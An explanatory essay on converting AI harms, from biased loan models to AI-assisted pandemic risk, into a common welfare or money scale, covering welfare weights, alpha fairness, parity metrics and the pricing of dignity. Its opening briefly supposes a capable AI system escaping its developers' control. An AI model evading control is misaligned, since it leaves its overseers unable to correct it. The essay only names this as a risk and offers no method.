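# Welfare and Money Measures as a Common Scale for AI Harms

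## Why put AI harms on one scale, and what a scale needs

AI systems can harm people in very different ways. A model that screens loan applicants may turn down members of one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy members of another. A more capable system might help someone build a biological weapon, or might escape its developers' control. Researchers on AI fairness report harms like the loan refusals as gaps between groups, while researchers on catastrophic AI risk report the chance of a disaster. A common scale would express both harms in a single unit, such as money, welfare (how well a person's life goes for that person) or years of healthy life, so that people could compare and add them. Governments have long used such scales for road safety and medicine. Using one for AI is newer and more contested, partly because many people think discrimination should not be traded against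 other goods at all.

Anyone dividing a limited budget among AI harms needs a scale to compare them. Suppose a regulator has £10 million to spend on AI harms and two reports to act on. The first concerns a bank whose lending model approves 60% of the 80,000 people in group A who apply each year, and 50% of the 20,000 equally creditworthy people who apply from group B. The second is a forecast of a 1 in 10,000 chance that, over the next ten years, someone uses AI to start a pandemic that kills a million people.

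The regulator cannot use either number alone to decide how to split the money. The loan figure, a gap of 10 percentage points, is a parity metric, which measures fairness by comparing a rate between groups. It does not measure how much a refusal harms the person refused. The bank could bring the metric to zero by approving another 2,000 people in group B or by turning down another 8,000 in group A. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) makes the general point that fairness constraints can equalise a benefit but cannot express how much benefit there is overall. The forecast does include a death toll, but nobody can check the probability of an unprecedented event against past cases. Although 10% is a thousand times 0.01%, the ratio is meaningless because the first figure is a difference in approval rates and the second is the chance of an event.

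### How the two fields came to measure harm differently

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the split to different academic origins. Fairness research grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Fairness researchers tend to hold egalitarian or prioritarian values, meaning that they care about equality or give extra concern to the people who carry most of society's burdens. Safety research has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control theory, and many safety researchers now want above all to prevent human extinction. Their values are mainly utilitarian, in that they aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Bristow and colleagues stress that many researchers fit neither description.

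This plausibly explains the choice of metric. People who ask who carries the burden need to compare groups, and they can usually calculate the comparison from records of past decisions. No such records exist for an event that has never happened, so people who worry about one must work with a probability.

The two communities also argue about resources. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, and objections from researchers who thought it diverted attention from harms already under way. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sees this competition for attention and money as the main source of the conflict, though he doubts that the total is fixed. He cites a study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained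 attention and resources on balance during 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction risk. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns became more supportive of work on ethics problems. Häggström, whose own sympathies lie mostly with safety research, considers neither result conclusive. Even if both hold up, they are evidence about whole fields over a year or so, and the regulator in the example still has only £10 million.

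A common scale could help with part of this dispute. Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is and, independently, about whose interests should come first. Converting harms to one unit treats the probability and the weighting of people as separate inputs, so a reader can change either and see how much the result changes.

### The five steps of a conversion

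Any conversion to a common scale has five steps: naming the outcomes, valuing them in one unit, weighting them by who bears them, multiplying by probability and discounting by date, and adding the results. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the manual British officials follow when assessing public spending and regulation, covers all five.

**Naming the outcomes** means listing what happens to people, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The outcomes of the bank's 10-point gap include 2,000 people going without loans, the more expensive credit they take instead, the businesses they do not start and the insult of unequal treatment. For the pandemic, they include deaths, illness and lost output. Some outcomes are hard to price. The UK government gives national security as an example, and asks officials to quantify such effects where they can and describe them where they cannot.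 It also suggests using a switching value, which is the value at which a decision would change. Suppose correcting the bank's model costs £1 million more than the gains that can be priced. The correction breaks even if sparing each of the 2,000 people the insult is worth £500, so the regulator can ask whether that seems too much or too little.

**Valuing in one unit** can use either of two money measures. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to gain a benefit or avoid a harm. If an applicant would pay up to £300 to have a fair model assess her instead of a biased one, her willingness to pay is £300. Willingness to accept is the least she would take to put up with the harm, which might be £900 for agreeing to the biased model. Carson, Flores and Meade (2000) explain that the appropriate measure depends on who holds the right to the good in question. If applicants are already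 entitled to equal treatment, the relevant figure is £900. The choice matters for discrimination because the law in many countries grants this entitlement, and because a person's income limits what she can pay but not what she can demand.

For deaths, the usual unit is the value of a statistical life, which is the total a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives this figure for analyses with a base year of 2025; the figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The UK government uses a similar measure, the value of a prevented fatality, and insists that it is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. This distinction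 matters for AI harms because a pandemic that kills a million people is a large event even if its probability is small, and what people pay for slightly safer roads may be a poor guide to what they would pay to prevent it.

Health economists often prefer the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which multiplies years of life by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and a treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds one more. Converting QALYs into money requires choosing how much each one is worth. The Regulatory Policy Committee, in *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), noted that the British health department used £70,000 per QALY when it appraised policies, while NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service, generally used £20,000 to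 £30,000. The department therefore valued a year of healthy life at 2.3 to 3.5 times NICE's figure.

The UK government tells officials to start from market prices, then to infer values from what people do, and to use surveys only when they lack good evidence of behaviour, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. Neither protection from a biased lender nor protection from a global catastrophe has an obvious market price, so estimates of their value tend to depend on the weaker methods.

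**Weighting by person** requires a social welfare function, a rule that combines everyone's welfare into one number for society. Suppose two people have welfare of 8 and 2, and a policy would change these to 6.5 and 3. A plain sum falls from 10 to 9.5, so the policy looks bad. If the worse-off person counts double, the total rises from 12 to 12.5 and the policy looks good. Rosenfeld and Xu define welfare as the average of individual benefits, using weights a planner chooses for each person, and point out that equal weights are also a choice.

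The UK government has a formula for the welfare weight, the importance of a gain to a particular group:

Welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group median income)^1.3

It uses household incomes adjusted for household size. If the national median is £36,000 and the group's is £24,000, the weight is 1.5^1.3, or about 1.69, and a £100 loss to the group counts as £169. A group with twice the national median gets a weight of about 0.41. Only income affects the weight, so a loss to a well-off applicant whom the bank refuses because of her ethnicity counts for less than the same loss to an average person. The UK government does ask officials to show separately how a proposal affects groups that equality law protects, but any extra wrong of discrimination is included in the total only if someone has already listed it and given it a monetary value.

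**Multiplying by probability** gives expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability. A pandemic that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and would kill a million people counts as 100 expected deaths. Using expected harm is a convention that people can reject. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a paper on how to measure the harm that AI decisions cause, lists rival rules for choosing under uncertainty. One of them, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad and needs no probabilities. Expected harm does include tail risk (a very large harm with a small probability), which other summaries can miss. A 90% confidence interval for deaths from the pandemic runs from zero to zero, because there is a 99.99% chance that it never happens. The UK government warns officials about this weakness of confidence intervals.

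**Discounting by date** then gives less weight to harms further in the future. At the standard British rate of 3.5% a year, £1,000 in five years' time counts as £842 today, and £1,000 in thirty years as £356. Effects on life and health are discounted at a lower rate of 1.5%, so £1,000 in thirty years counts as £640. These rates may change. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends 3% for ordinary projects, including health projects, and 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe systemic risks, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism. A programme against AI-assisted pandemics would seem to qualify for the lower rate. According to the review, one percentage point of the present 3.5% is an allowance for catastrophic risk. Officials who apply the 3.5% rate to the benefits of preventing a catastrophe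 are therefore reducing those benefits to allow for the chance that a catastrophe happens.

**Adding** is the last step. With the earlier ones it gives:

Total expected harm = Σ (w × p × v) ÷ (1 + r)^t

The sum runs over every person and every possible outcome, where v is the value of the harm to that person, w the person's welfare weight, p the probability, r the discount rate and t the number of years until the harm occurs. For one applicant in group B, the probability is the gap, an extra 10% chance of refusal. If a refusal costs her £1,000 five years from now, which discounts to £842, and her weight is 1.69, her expected harm is 1.69 × 0.1 × £842, or about £143. Over 20,000 applicants, that makes roughly £2.9 million a year. The £1,000 is invented, and both harm figures rise or fall in proportion to it.

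Adding harms together also means that many small losses can outweigh one large one, and it assumes that a unit of harm to one person is comparable with a unit to another. *Quantifying Harm* treats this as a separate difficulty, and notes that a question of fairness remains even for those who accept it. No neutral authority exists to settle such choices. In the United States, for example, the White House budget office put a new version of its manual for regulatory analysis into force in 2024, then withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts.

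### Three uses of a common scale

People who argue over whether AI harms belong on one scale often have different uses for the scale in mind, and a valid objection to one use may not apply to another.

To set priorities, an official only needs to rank problems, so rough numbers are enough unless an error changes the ranking. Some work of this kind uses no prices. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the judgements of 272 experts about many AI risks together, and *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, sorts the models' uses into bands by how severe the harm from bias would be. The objection that discrimination is a wrong and not a cost is weaker here, because examining the pandemic first does not wrong the refused borrowers. However, a regulator who put bias second every year would owe them an explanation.

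To set spending, the regulator needs to estimate how much harm the next pound would remove. Say the lending bias does £3 million of harm and the catastrophic risk amounts to £150 million. If £1 million would remove 90% of the bias but only 1% of the risk, it would prevent £2.7 million of harm if spent on the bias and £1.5 million if spent on the risk, so it is better spent on the smaller problem. Errors in the forecast change these estimates in proportion. If the true chance of the pandemic is 1 in a million, the expected deaths drop from 100 to 1. The UK government tells officials not to use summary figures, such as the ratio of benefits to costs, to compare proposals with different objectives. Read strictly, that forbids the regulator's comparison. The warning is sound, because such figures leave out whatever nobody could price, and the omissions differ between objectives. But someone will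 divide the £10 million regardless, and any division implies a view about what preventing each harm is worth. It seems better to state that view, with the unpriced effects listed beside it, than to leave it implicit.

Using a common scale to justify permitting one harm to avoid another raises a separate problem. A company might want to screen the customers of a biology AI system with a filter that wrongly blocks many scientists from certain countries, arguing that the filter lowers the chance of a pandemic. If the regulator approves because the expected deaths avoided outweigh the expected harm to the scientists, it permits an injury to particular people for the benefit of others. Cost-benefit analysis allows this in principle even if nobody compensates the scientists. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues against such unlimited offsetting and would allow gains and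 losses to be added up only above agreed floors, so that gains in convenience, for instance, could not automatically make up for the loss of a community's basic health. This rule handles trivial gains well but helps less with the filter, because a pandemic would also push people below the floors. Others believe in a constraint against discrimination, meaning a rule that applies even when breaking it would produce more total good. They would reject the filter however large its expected net benefit, but could still consistently use the same figures to decide what to investigate first.

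For now, anyone who wants to use the scale in any of these ways has to assemble it from separate research. No preprint appears to take both a discrimination harm and a catastrophic AI risk through all five steps in one unit, though a journal article or an unpublished government appraisal may do so. Work on the welfare effects of classifiers, such as Rosenfeld and Xu's, covers loans, jobs and school places, while work on spending to reduce catastrophic risk covers survival and consumption. For example, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that in some scenarios society would give up 70% or more of yearly consumption to cut a 10% risk of extinction to zero. The calculation uses a single representative individual, so it can't show gaps between groups.

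## Turning fairness gaps into gains and losses of welfare

The bank's 10-point gap counts approvals, so putting it on a common scale requires specifying what an approval does for the person who gets it. Since about 2018, some computer scientists and economists have worked on this conversion. They treat a classifier, a model that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse", as a way of handing out a scarce good. Each loan changes an applicant's welfare, and a social welfare function combines the changes.

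Ordinary machine learning already contains a rough version of this calculation. Developers usually train a classifier to make as few errors as possible. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that this amounts to maximising a welfare function in which each person gets one unit of welfare from a correct prediction and none from a wrong one, and everyone's unit counts equally. Few regulators would knowingly choose this function, because it treats a reliable borrower whom the bank refuses as no worse off than an unreliable borrower whom it approves.

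### The weights implied by a classifier's decisions

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, imagine a planner who has a fixed number of loans to give out and wants to maximise

W = Σ w × u

where u is a person's welfare and w is her welfare weight. The weights add up to 1. Normally a planner starts with the weights and looks for the best allocation. Hu and Chen work backwards: they start with the decisions a classifier has made and look for weights under which a planner would have made the same ones. They prove that such weights always exist.

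The proof is easiest to follow for something divisible, such as money, where each extra pound adds a little less welfare than the one before. At the best allocation, the planner cannot raise W by moving a pound from one person to another. The weight times the welfare gained from one more pound must therefore be the same for everybody, which gives

w = k ÷ m

where m is the person's gain from a little more of the good and k is a constant that depends on the budget. If another £100 would add 2 units to one person's welfare and 4 to another's, and the planner still thinks the split is right, the first person's weight must be twice the second's.

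Loans are yes-or-no decisions, so Hu and Chen replace the gain from one more pound with the whole gain from an approval. This makes the result weaker than it looks, because if weight times gain is the same for every applicant, the planner does not care who gets the loans. The bank's decisions are optimal, but so is approving any other group of the same size.

An earlier paper, Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, gives a more informative version. There the planner must prefer one applicant to another whenever the classifier gives the first a higher score. She ranks applicants by weight times gain and works down the list until the loans run out, so any weights that reproduce the classifier's ranking will do. When the gain from a loan depends on income, the weights take the form

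weight = f(score) × k ÷ (gain from a loan at that income)

where f is any increasing function. Take two applicants with the same score and incomes of £20,000 and £40,000. Say a loan adds £2,000 to each one's yearly income, and welfare is the logarithm of income. The poorer applicant gains 0.095 units and the richer one 0.049. If the bank treats them alike because their scores are equal, it has implicitly given the richer applicant about 1.95 times the weight.

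These weights apply to welfare, not money, so the difference between them is less bad than it sounds. The bank counts £2,000 the same in either person's hands, as any cost-benefit analysis without welfare weights does. The UK government's formula would count it 2.46 times as much for the poorer applicant. The figure of 1.95 also depends on the assumption that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. If welfare rose in proportion to income, the two weights would be equal. Only the product of weight and welfare gain affects who gets a loan, so nobody can work out the weights from the bank's decisions without first assuming how much welfare each person gains.

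Fairness rules change the implied weights. In *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data: Score-Based Classifiers for Welfare-Aware Machine Learning*, Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study a lender that maximises profit under a parity constraint, a cap that developers build into the model to limit the gap between groups. They prove that this lender makes the same choices as one with no cap that maximises a mixture of profit and welfare. The welfare part assigns a positive value to approving someone from the disadvantaged group and a negative value to approving someone from the advantaged group. As the cap tightens, welfare makes up a larger share of the mixture.

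For the bank, closing the gap completely might mean approving people in group B on whom it expects to lose up to £40. Group A is four times as large, so each approval there shifts the group's approval rate by a quarter as much. To equalise the rates at the lowest cost, the bank would then refuse anyone in group A on whom it expects to make less than £10. It acts as if each approval in group B earned a £40 bonus and each approval in group A cost a £10 penalty. The £40 is the cost of the cap to the bank at the margin. It doesn't estimate what a loan is worth to the applicant, and it would change with a different pool of applicants. The £10 penalty is even less like a measure of welfare, since a loan presumably helps people in group A too, and their approvals are penalised only because refusing them narrows the gap.

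### How a stricter parity constraint can hurt both groups

Suppose the law forbids the bank to use separate cutoffs for the two groups, and it has three models to choose from.

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Bank's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | £10 million |
| 2 | 48% | 45% | 3 points | £9 million |
| 3 | 60% | 58% | 2 points | £8 million |

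Without regulation, the bank uses Model 1. A regulator then caps the gap at 5 points. Models 2 and 3 both comply, and the bank picks Model 2 because it is more profitable. Compared with Model 1, 9,600 fewer people in group A and 1,000 fewer in group B get loans, and the bank earns £1 million less. Both groups and the bank would have preferred Model 1, despite its larger gap. A regulator who insists on Model 2 over Model 1 therefore violates the Pareto principle, the rule that a change which makes everyone better off is an improvement.

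Hu and Chen prove in their 2019 paper that a standard training method can produce this kind of result. They study the support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary through the data and accepts the people on one side. As developers tighten the parity constraint, the boundary shifts. A small shift may not cross anybody, in which case the model fits its data less well but every applicant gets the same decision as before. When the boundary does cross someone, the decision about her changes. If she goes from approved to refused, her group's approval rate falls, the other group's stays the same, and nobody gains. Hu and Chen conclude that a decision-maker who always prefers the stricter constraint does not respect the Pareto principle.

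They tested this on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records used to train models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated a positive prediction as the benefit and compared women with men. The constraint affected the model only at tolerances below about 0.175, because the model already satisfied it at looser settings. As the tolerance fell, the groups' welfare went up and down, and some stricter settings were worse for at least one party and better for none than looser ones nearby.

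This is good evidence that the problem can occur, but little evidence of how often it does. Hu and Chen capped the covariance between a person's group and her distance from the boundary, which is easier to optimise than the gap in positive predictions, but a lower covariance does not guarantee a smaller gap. Capping the gap directly might remove some of the perverse settings, although Hu and Chen argue that many similar constraints would behave the same way. They also measure a group's welfare only by the share of its members who get a positive prediction, so a change that makes a group worse off by this measure may still benefit some of its members.

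Even so, a smaller gap is not by itself evidence that anyone is better off, and a regulator should ask how the bank closed it. A person who values equality for its own sake can accept the proof and still prefer Model 2. (Economists have proved a general version of this conflict, for any value other than welfare.)

### Alpha fairness as a way to choose between metrics

The Pareto principle settles only the easy cases. Moving from Model 1 to Model 3 helps 1,600 people in group B and costs the bank £2 million, and weighing one against the other takes a full social welfare function. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a well-known family of them called alpha fairness:

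W = Σ u^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), for any α of 0 or more except 1

W = Σ ln u, for α = 1

At α = 0 this is a plain sum of welfare. As α rises, gains to badly off people count for more, and as α approaches infinity, only the worst-off person matters. At α = 1 it gives the mathematician John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should divide a gain. For small gains, a person with welfare u has a weight of 1 ÷ u^α. The UK government's income weights have the same form, with α at 1.3 and income in place of welfare.

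The table shows the effect of α for a lender with one loan to give and three applicants. Each of the last three columns shows how much W rises if a different applicant gets the loan.

| Applicant | Welfare without loan | Welfare with loan | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 14 | **4** | 0.336 | 0.029 |
| Ben | 4 | 7 | 3 | **0.560** | 0.107 |
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.405 | **0.167** |

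At α = 0 the loan goes to Ann, who gains most. At α = 1 it goes to Ben, whose welfare grows by the largest proportion. At α = 2 it goes to Cara, who gains least but starts lowest. Chen and colleagues prove that the same procedure works for any number of loans. The lender calculates how much W would rise from approving each applicant, then approves those with the largest increases.

They use this rule to judge three common parity metrics. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, as in the bank example. Equalised odds, in the form Chen and colleagues use, requires equal approval rates among qualified people. Predictive rate parity requires that qualified people make up the same share of those approved in each group. These metrics often conflict. For example, the news organisation ProPublica called COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, unfair because it failed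 equalised odds, while its maker, Northpointe, called it fair because it satisfied predictive rate parity. Chen and colleagues argue that social welfare can serve as a "common currency" for choosing between such metrics.

In their model, a protected group starts with lower welfare than everyone else, and people within each group differ in how much they gain from selection. They compare three situations:

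- Protected people gain somewhat less than others, as when their job interviews lead to fewer jobs.
- Some protected people gain more than anybody else, as when a university admits talented students from poor families.
- Selection harms a third of the protected group, as when borrowers who cannot repay lose their homes.

Equal approval rates maximise welfare only at particular values of α, usually low ones. In the interview case, with 60% of all candidates selected, the value is 0.833. At α = 1, the most widely defended setting, the best policy usually selects a larger share of the protected group than of the rest, so demographic parity requires too little. In the mortgage case, equal rates require too much, because the lender has to approve people who gain very little or lose. Once the lender approves more than two thirds of all applicants, equal rates do not maximise welfare at any value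 of α.

Equalised odds is less useful when the number of places matches the number of qualified people. A decision-maker can then satisfy it only by selecting exactly those who qualify, which one who cared only about accuracy would do anyway. When places are scarcer, equalised odds can be useful, but it generally corresponds to a lower α than demographic parity does. Predictive rate parity is almost automatic when places are scarce, since nearly everyone selected is qualified. Chen and colleagues think it is meaningful only when decision-makers select many more people than qualify, as a parole board might.

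Chen and colleagues chose the gains in each situation for illustration, and different gains would change the 0.833. Their work gives people who disagree about demographic parity two other questions to discuss. They can ask how much members of each group gain from a loan, which is a factual question, though a hard one, and how much priority the worse off should get.

### Setting α behind a veil of ignorance

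*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) answers the second of those questions with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. A developer choosing between models should imagine that she will become one of the people the model classifies, without knowing which one. If she dislikes risk, she will accept a slightly lower average benefit to avoid the chance of a very bad outcome. Her α is higher the more average benefit she would give up.

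One of their examples has five people. One model gives each of them a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model scores better on a measure of inequality, even though the second gives one person only 0.02 less and the other four at least 0.1 more. At α = 0.5, the welfare function amounts to averaging the square roots of the benefits, which gives 0.894 for the first model and 0.996 for the second. When two models have the same average benefit, however, the more equal one always scores higher on the welfare function.

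Rawls thought that people behind the veil would look only at the worst-off position. That is the limit as α approaches infinity, where the equal model is better, at 0.8 against 0.78. The veil therefore does not determine the value of α, but it turns a question about equality into one about risk, which researchers can at least ask people about in experiments.

Heidari and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method that makes the model as accurate as possible while keeping average welfare above a floor. In the bank example, a floor on the welfare of applicants could rule out Model 2 while still allowing Model 1. No cap on the gap can do that, because Model 2 has the smaller gap. On COMPAS records, raising the floor reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the differences in error rates between racial groups. It also made the model somewhat less accurate.

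However, welfare on its own is highest when everybody gets the favourable label, which for COMPAS means rating every defendant as low risk. This follows from the values that Heidari and colleagues chose, which are 0 for a defendant wrongly rated high risk, 1 for a correct rating and 1.5 for a defendant wrongly rated low risk. The sum leaves out the people whom a released defendant might go on to harm, so only the accuracy requirement stops the model from rating everyone low risk. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, list the bank, its stockholders and the wider community as possible stakeholders in mortgage decisions, then count only the applicants for simplicity. Leaving out the lender and its other customers makes any extra approval look like a gain with no offsetting loss.

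### Inequality within groups, and who chooses the objective

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) object to parity metrics for two reasons. First, most of these metrics test whether the model treats people of equal merit equally, and merit means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict, such as an applicant's productivity. If an employer could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit, its decisions would be fair by definition, no matter how unequal the resulting incomes were or why some applicants were more productive. Second, the metrics cover only what happens inside the algorithm. Treating people unequally in one decision may reduce inequality in society if it offsets a disadvantage that some of them face elsewhere.

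Parity metrics also don't account for differences within each group. Kasy and Abebe calculate the weights that someone would give each person if they cared only about the difference between two groups' average outcomes. If group B makes up 20% of applicants, each of its members has a weight of 5 and each member of group A has a weight of −1.25. These weights have the same four-to-one ratio as the £40 bonus and £10 penalty, and they don't vary with how well off a person is. The bank's gap closes by the same amount whether the 2,000 extra loans go to people like Ann or people like Cara, but at α = 2, the loans to people like Cara raise W nearly six times as much.

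Like Hu and Chen, Kasy and Abebe ask what welfare weights would make a set of decisions optimal, but they interpret the answer as a measure of power. On this view, someone whose interests carry a large implied weight has a large influence on the algorithm's objective. This seems a useful way to describe a lending model that the bank owns and that applicants cannot alter. But as with any implied weight, unless someone knows how much each person gains from a decision, a large weight may only reflect an underestimate of that person's gain.

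### Who decides what a decision is worth

Every result so far depends on u, and in most of this work the researchers set it themselves. Hu and Chen count each positive prediction as one unit for whoever gets it. In Rosenfeld and Xu's account, a real or imaginary planner sets the weights, and they list the need for a planner among the standard criticisms of welfare economics. For a private lender, the planner would in practice be the lender or its regulator. Applicants could be asked how much a favourable decision would help them, but Rosenfeld and Xu note that people who want one have a reason to exaggerate.

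Another problem is that using the model's own predictions can bring its bias into the welfare calculation that should help correct it. For mortgages, Chen and Hooker suggest measuring an applicant's welfare as her predicted chance of repaying multiplied by the size of the loan. If applicants in group B repay 90% of the time but the model predicts 72%, a £10,000 loan to one of them counts as 7,200 units of welfare instead of 9,000.

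Random error can also reduce welfare. In one experiment, Rolf and colleagues chose which abalone (a shellfish) a fishery should harvest, and defined welfare as higher when the fishery took older animals. When trained on 33 animals, their method could trade profit against welfare sensibly. When trained on 16, its estimates were so poor that giving any weight to welfare reduced the welfare it achieved.

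Alpha fairness can also give different results depending on where the welfare scale starts. The function requires everyone's welfare to be above zero, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a constant to everyone's score if it is not. This can change who gets the loan, except at α = 0. For example, if we add 10 to all the welfare figures for Ann, Ben and Cara, the loan at α = 2 goes to Ben, and Cara drops from first place to last.

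The zero point matters even more when the scale has to cover deaths. If death is set at 0, as it is for the QALY, and α is 1 or above, W falls without limit as anyone's welfare approaches zero, so one death outweighs any number of loan refusals. Someone comparing biased lending with a pandemic would settle the answer by choosing these values, before looking at any evidence about either harm.

### What happens to equal treatment

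Suppose a bank has five loans for ten applicants, five from group A and five from group B, and each applicant would have a welfare of 7 with a loan and 4 without one. Alpha fairness gives the same total whether the bank gives all the loans to group A or draws lots, whatever α is, because the function depends on how well off people are and not on who they are. Heidari and colleagues list this property, called symmetry, among the basic requirements for a welfare function, and they note as an advantage that their measure needs no data on group membership. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the protected group gets priority because it starts out poorer. If a bank discriminated against a group that was as well off as everyone else, the function would show no loss.

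A defender of the welfare approach can add the insult of discrimination to u, so that a refusal based on ethnicity lowers welfare more than an ordinary refusal. This works when the applicant knows why the bank refused her. An applicant who never finds out, and who gets the same loan from another bank the next day, has lost almost nothing by this measure, yet many people would say the first bank wronged her. Giving group B a higher weight regardless of its income would make the function respond, but the reason for that weight would come from outside welfare theory.

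Hu and Chen accept part of this point. They call welfare a partial but important perspective, and say there are reasons to limit inequality that a utilitarian sum does not reflect. That seems right. Parity metrics describe how an institution treats groups, while welfare measures describe how people fare, so someone who cares about both will need to report both. Someone who checks only parity won't notice when the bank picks Model 2, and someone who checks only welfare won't notice when it gives all five loans to group A.

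### Measuring the effects of systems in use

Neither kind of measure is very informative if it covers only the model's output. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". His criticism of fairness metrics applies equally to a welfare figure that only counts positive predictions. The Adult and COMPAS datasets are collections of past records, so tests on them cannot show how a different decision would have changed anyone's life. Rosenfeld and Xu, in the 2026 version of their paper, argue for welfare as a core principle of machine learning, but they do not measure welfare in a working system.

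Rolf and colleagues came closer with data on 39,817 videos that YouTube's algorithm had promoted. They based each video's quality on an estimate of how likely it was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory, and its profit on its number of views. Starting from the selection with the most engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further along the trade-off between the two, raising quality by 0.3% meant giving up 5.2% of engagement. The early gains suggest that a platform could do some good while losing almost no engagement. But Rolf and colleagues calculated these figures from existing data without changing what anyone saw, and a video's quality score doesn't measure its viewers' welfare.

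Kasy and Abebe propose auditing algorithms by their causal effects on people. For a small change to a lending model, the change in welfare is roughly

Σ (change in chance of approval) × (effect of approval on the person's outcome) × (welfare weight)

The bank can calculate the change in approval chances from its own records, and a regulator can choose the weights. The effect of approval is harder to estimate, because an auditor would have to compare similar people whom the bank approved and refused, such as those just above and just below its cutoff, and follow them long enough to see how the loan affected their incomes or debts. Kasy and Abebe also allow the outcome to be the sum of money that an applicant would consider just as good as getting the loan.

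## Putting a price on discrimination

If a loan applicant would accept £1,000 in place of the loan, that sum measures what the loan is worth to her, but not the insult of being refused because of her ethnicity. That insult has no market price, but officials, judges and economists have put monetary values on it or on similar harms. Their figures range from 5 cents to several hundred thousand dollars, mostly because they were measuring different things.

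### Dignity in American regulation

The US Department of Justice's 2010 rule *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services* set new standards for disabled access to public buildings. One of the most expensive changes was extra floor space beside the toilet in single-user restrooms, which lets wheelchair users move onto the seat from the side without help.

The department began by pricing the time this would save. In rooms with outward-opening doors, an expert panel put the saving at about five and a half minutes a visit, worth roughly 90 cents at the department's rate of just under $10 an hour. The costs still exceeded the priced benefits by $454 million, or $32.6 million a year. The department had no figure for safety, independence and freedom from stigma and humiliation, so it worked out what they would have to be worth for the requirement to break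 even:

$32.6 million ÷ 677 million visits a year = just under 5 cents a visit

For rooms with inward-opening doors, $19.14 million divided by 8.7 million visits is about $2.20 per visit. Based on its own experience and judgement, the department thought 5 cents was far too low and $2.20 was about right or somewhat low.

These are switching values, like the £500 per person at which correcting the bank's model breaks even. The department calculated what it costs to protect people on each visit, not what their dignity is worth. Needing a stranger's help in a toilet is presumably just as humiliating whichever way the door opens, yet the second figure is about 45 times the first, because far fewer people use the rooms it covers and each room costs more to alter. An official who thinks the protection is worth a dollar a visit can use the figures to approve the first change and reject the second.

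Two years later the department did put prices on a violation of dignity. The Department of Justice's *Prison Rape Elimination Act Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2012) concerns sexual abuse in custody, not discrimination, but it uses both money measures that an analyst of discrimination would have to choose between. For willingness to pay, the department relied on a survey by the economist Mark Cohen and colleagues, which asked Americans whether they would vote to charge every household a given sum to prevent one in ten crimes of a certain type in their community. The answers implied that a community would pay $237,000 to prevent one rape, or about $310,000 in 2011 prices. For willingness to accept, the department added up the costs to a victim. The largest was pain and lost quality of life, which earlier researchers had estimated from jury awards. The total for the most serious category of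 abuse was $480,000 for an adult and $675,000 for a juvenile.

Full compliance with the new standards would cost $468.5 million a year. Based on the cost figures for victims' suffering, compliance would pay for itself if it spared 1,671 people a year, out of an estimated 209,400 victims. The department could not price many other benefits, including better public health and less fear among prisoners' families, so it left them out of the sum. Among these unpriced benefits, it ranked prisoners' constitutional rights highest and described them as an expression of the country's commitment to dignity and equality.

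The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky (2014) argues in *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* that agencies should deliberately leave dignity unpriced and still weigh it against money. Part of her case is that if wheelchair users turned out to be willing to pay more than 5 cents a visit for an accessible toilet room, nobody could tell how much of that was for dignity and how much for safety. She also fears that a price from one setting will be reused in others. Anyone building a common scale would be tempted to do this. If they had no estimate for biased lending, they would look for the nearest available figure, even if it came from a study of toilet rooms.

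Bayefsky's main objection would apply even if the price were accurate. An agency that rejects a rule because it costs too much can still acknowledge that people have lost something with no equivalent in money. Once the agency puts a price on dignity, it treats that loss as only a sum smaller than the cost of the rule. Another legal scholar, Arden Rowell, replies that people spend money on things they consider beyond price, so their willingness to pay at least partly measures how much they value them. Rowell adds that refusing to price these things treats them as if people would pay nothing for them. Bayefsky answers that refusing to price dignity is different from refusing to spend money on it.

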